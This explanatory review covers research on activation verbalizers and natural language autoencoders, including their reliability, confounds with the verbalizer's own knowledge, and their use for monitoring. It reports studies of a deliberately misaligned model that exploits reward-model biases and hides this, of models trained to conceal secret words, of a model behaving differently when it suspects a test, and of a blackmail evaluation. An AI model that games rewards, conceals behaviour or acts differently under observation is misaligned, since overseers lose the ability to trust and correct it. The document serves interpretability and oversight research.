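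2. The verbalizer receives h, but not the text, and writes a description z of less than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. The error is the squared distance between h and ĥ.
5. The researchers adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error. They also use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

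They report the result as

score = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation),

so 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect.

An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

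The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and often before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They point out that an unprompted description is better evidence here than an answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because the question suggests what to guess.

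### Text, target or verbalizer

If the target M processes a text x and the verbalizer V describes the resulting activation, the description is

z = V(M(x)).

A correct statement in the description z may come from the text, from what the target knows, or from what the verbalizer knows. To find out whether it comes from the target, a researcher would have to change what the target knows while keeping the text and the verbalizer the same, then see whether the description changes to match. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers provide privileged information, which they define as information someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

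Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier work, in which the verbalizer answers questions such as which currency a country uses, which sport an athlete plays or which constellation a star belongs to. A response counts as correct if the right answer appears in its first 20 tokens. They added a baseline that used no activations and gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, the baseline and LIT both scored 0.64 on average, and Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Patchscopes did badly even though it produced an answer for every layer of the verbalizer and needed only one of them to be right.

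LIT beat the baseline on a few tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport with Llama (0.84 against 0.76). This may be partly because LIT gives short answers, while an ordinary model can use up its 20 tokens before answering. The verbalizer and the target know much the same things, so the baseline shows only that this benchmark can't determine whether the verbalizers used what the target knew.

A verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so Li and colleagues also checked whether the activations contain enough of it. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This method again scored 0.64 on average when it used the activations of every token. Text rebuilt from a single activation was worse, and matched Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks. The activations therefore contain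 the text in the sense that a decoder can recover it, but the researcher already has the text.

### Facts about invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target on biographies of and interviews with these people. In one version, the attributes suited the names, so someone with an Italian name might come from Italy. LIT then named the right country 72% of the time, against 36% for the baseline. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target, LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so the verbalizers were mostly inferring the attributes from the names.

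In a third version, the attributes were as fictitious as the people. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned them, but both verbalizers scored zero on all six. They then trained the verbalizer on facts of this kind as well, and finally paired the trained verbalizer with a target that had never learned them. These are the average scores over the six attributes:

| Target has learned the facts | Verbalizer has learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
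|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizers did no better when the target had learned the facts than when it hadn't. The experiment is in effect both a removal test and a substitution test, with the verbalizer's weights as the store. The verbalizer could answer only when its own weights contained the facts, and it then gave answers that the target had never learned. We would expect this if the activation carried the person's name and the verbalizer supplied the rest. The verbalizers also failed the novelty test, because they couldn't use the activations to state an attribute they had never learned themselves.

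Some of the scores in the lower two rows may be due to luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had many attempts at each question. But a lucky guess also comes from the verbalizer. The zeros are harder to interpret. The activations came from the first 15 layers, and the target may retrieve a person's favourite food only in later layers, so there may have been little for the verbalizers to find. A simple probe averaged only 0.25, which suggests that the activations carried some of the facts, but not in an easily readable form.

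Using an unrelated model as the verbalizer, which might avoid shared knowledge, worked badly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations with LIT, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six original tasks, where Llama had scored between 0.41 and 0.84. In these experiments, the models that read activations best were also the most likely to be able to answer without them.

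### Rebuilding the text first

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) addresses a related problem. When a verbalizer answers a question wrongly, nobody can tell whether it misread the activation or read it correctly and then made a mistake. The paper's method, AVPO, divides the work between two models. The first rebuilds the original text from the activation of the text's last token, without access to any question. The second answers questions using only the rebuilt text, which a researcher can also read.

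The first model did worse than the best existing verbalizer. Zhao and colleagues then had it write eight versions of each text and trained it to prefer those that kept the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. Invented names or numbers lowered a version's score. After several rounds of this training, AVPO beat the best existing method on Llama's activations by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about gist and 9.3 on questions about detail. On summaries of medical cases, it made up patients' names far less often than verbalizers trained to answer questions.

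The best score for detail was still 0.64 out of 1, so the method reduces made-up content but doesn't eliminate it. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the rewards during training and judged the main results. In the version with the largest gain on gist, more than a third of the rebuilt texts were mostly repeated phrases.

AVPO also lets both models draw on their own knowledge. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted. If the rebuilt text mentioned the ceremony but not the host, the second model might still name Reiner from memory. The training also rewards fidelity to the original text, and Li and colleagues' baseline needed only that text. A researcher could learn nothing from a perfect reconstruction about what the target had added to the text.

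### Subtracting one model from another

The confound also affects one of the most impressive results for natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford paper on the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training text contained nothing about it.

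But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held knowledge of the fictitious paper. The activation for a chocolate omelette might only have triggered that knowledge in the verbalizer. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy learned it from the same documents, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe. Reading the same activations with a verbalizer that had never learned about the paper would help answer that second question.

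Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did something close to this with other models. They took autoencoders trained on four original models and applied them to altered versions, each with extra training to conceal a different secret word. For the same prompt and the same token, they subtracted one activation from the other,

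Δ = h(altered model) − h(original model),

and gave the verbalizer the difference. For most of the altered models, the descriptions included the secret word. Reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results further, including for altered models left out of that training.

The verbalizer's weights can't explain this, because nothing in them connected an altered model with its secret. The user's question can't explain it either, because the most informative tokens came before it, where the text is the same whatever the user asks. The difference must therefore have determined the word. This is better evidence for containment than the chocolate omelette, though the difference may have conveyed little information, since identifying one of the 20 secret words takes about 4.3 bits. The result also passes only part of the novelty test, because the verbalizer had already learned all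 20 words and lacked only the link between each altered model and its secret.

Verbalizers train on whole activations, so it wasn't obvious that they could describe a difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked this with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They calculated

h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

and looked for "queen" in the description. Over 30,176 such combinations, the descriptions named the right word 80–87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never named the subtracted word. Perhaps the verbalizer found "king" and "woman" in the mixture and solved the analogy itself. But descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often, in 91–95% of cases. This makes the explanation less likely without excluding it, since a model can use a word's meaning without writing the word.

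In these experiments, a description counts as a success if the right word appears anywhere in it, however many false statements surround it. Subtraction should remove much of what the two models have in common, so there may be less irrelevant material to describe, but a high success rate doesn't show that the rest of the description is true.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The reconstruction score seems to guard against invention, because a made-up description should lead to the wrong activation. But the score depends only on whether the reconstructor can use the words, not on whether they are true. Suppose that a verbalizer V wrote "cat" wherever it should have written "dog", and vice versa, and that its reconstructor R had learned to swap them back. If π stands for any such reversible change to the descriptions, then

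R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

The score is exactly the same, although a reader of the new descriptions would be wrong about every cat and dog. Two models that train together could also develop a private code. A 500-token description can carry up to about 8,300 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and a readable paragraph leaves most of that capacity unused. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the warm start in early experiments, some descriptions became garbled while the score went up.

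The warm start, together with a penalty for drifting away from it, therefore keeps the words close to their ordinary meanings. But the warm start also trained the verbalizer to write the kind of text that Claude Opus 4.5 generated as guesses at what a language model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The descriptions were tested for private codes by paraphrasing them, reordering their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so little of the information was hidden in the exact wording or order. These tests could still miss a consistent change of meaning, because a false sentence stays false when it is paraphrased, reordered or translated.

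The score is also a poor guide to whether individual statements are true. One description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean royal chronicle, as a source mentioned in a text. The text was about Korean historical records but, according to the researchers, didn't mention this one. When they removed statements one at a time, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing a false statement on a related subject did more harm than removing an irrelevant one. Naming the wrong chronicle probably brings the estimate closer to the right activation than naming none, so training would do little to discourage it. The proportion of false statements stayed roughly constant while the score improved.

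Checking the descriptions against the text showed that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. No such check is available for statements about what the target is considering or planning.

Editing a description gives better evidence of what its words mean. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ends in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description at the end of the first line and changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the target's activation. About half the time, the rhyme changed as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". The edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids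 that problem. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. If the description had used "reward" to mean its opposite, the edit should have made even numbers more likely. The behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't seem to occur when they used the model through Anthropic's public interface.

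### Use in monitoring

Developers want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because it might then behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated this suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of tests. On seven of those 10, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests.

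When researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 sets of tests to look more realistic, the rate of flagged responses fell or stayed the same in all of them. This is expected if the descriptions reflect the model's suspicions. But rewriting a prompt also changes the text, and a verbalizer that recovers an artificial-looking exam question from an activation could infer from the question alone that it came from a test. In another experiment, they kept the text the same and steered the model towards awareness of testing. The rate rose in all six sets tested, which shows that the verbalizer responds to more than the text. It doesn't show that the model has the same suspicion without steering.

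The descriptions also missed suspicions that the model had written in its response. In a test of whether it would blackmail an engineer, the model's written suspicion that it might be in a test appeared more often in its responses than in the descriptions. One reason was that the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

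In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team wants to monitor activations directly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and monitors that read only what a model writes may therefore miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations. Verbalizers are one such technique. Their false statements do limited damage when investigators treat a description only as a lead to check by other means, as with the Russian answers. If the descriptions were the main safeguard, investigators might not look any further when a description failed to mention a problem. Checking everything a model writes would also take a lot of computation, because the autoencoder produces about 500 tokens of description for every token it examines.
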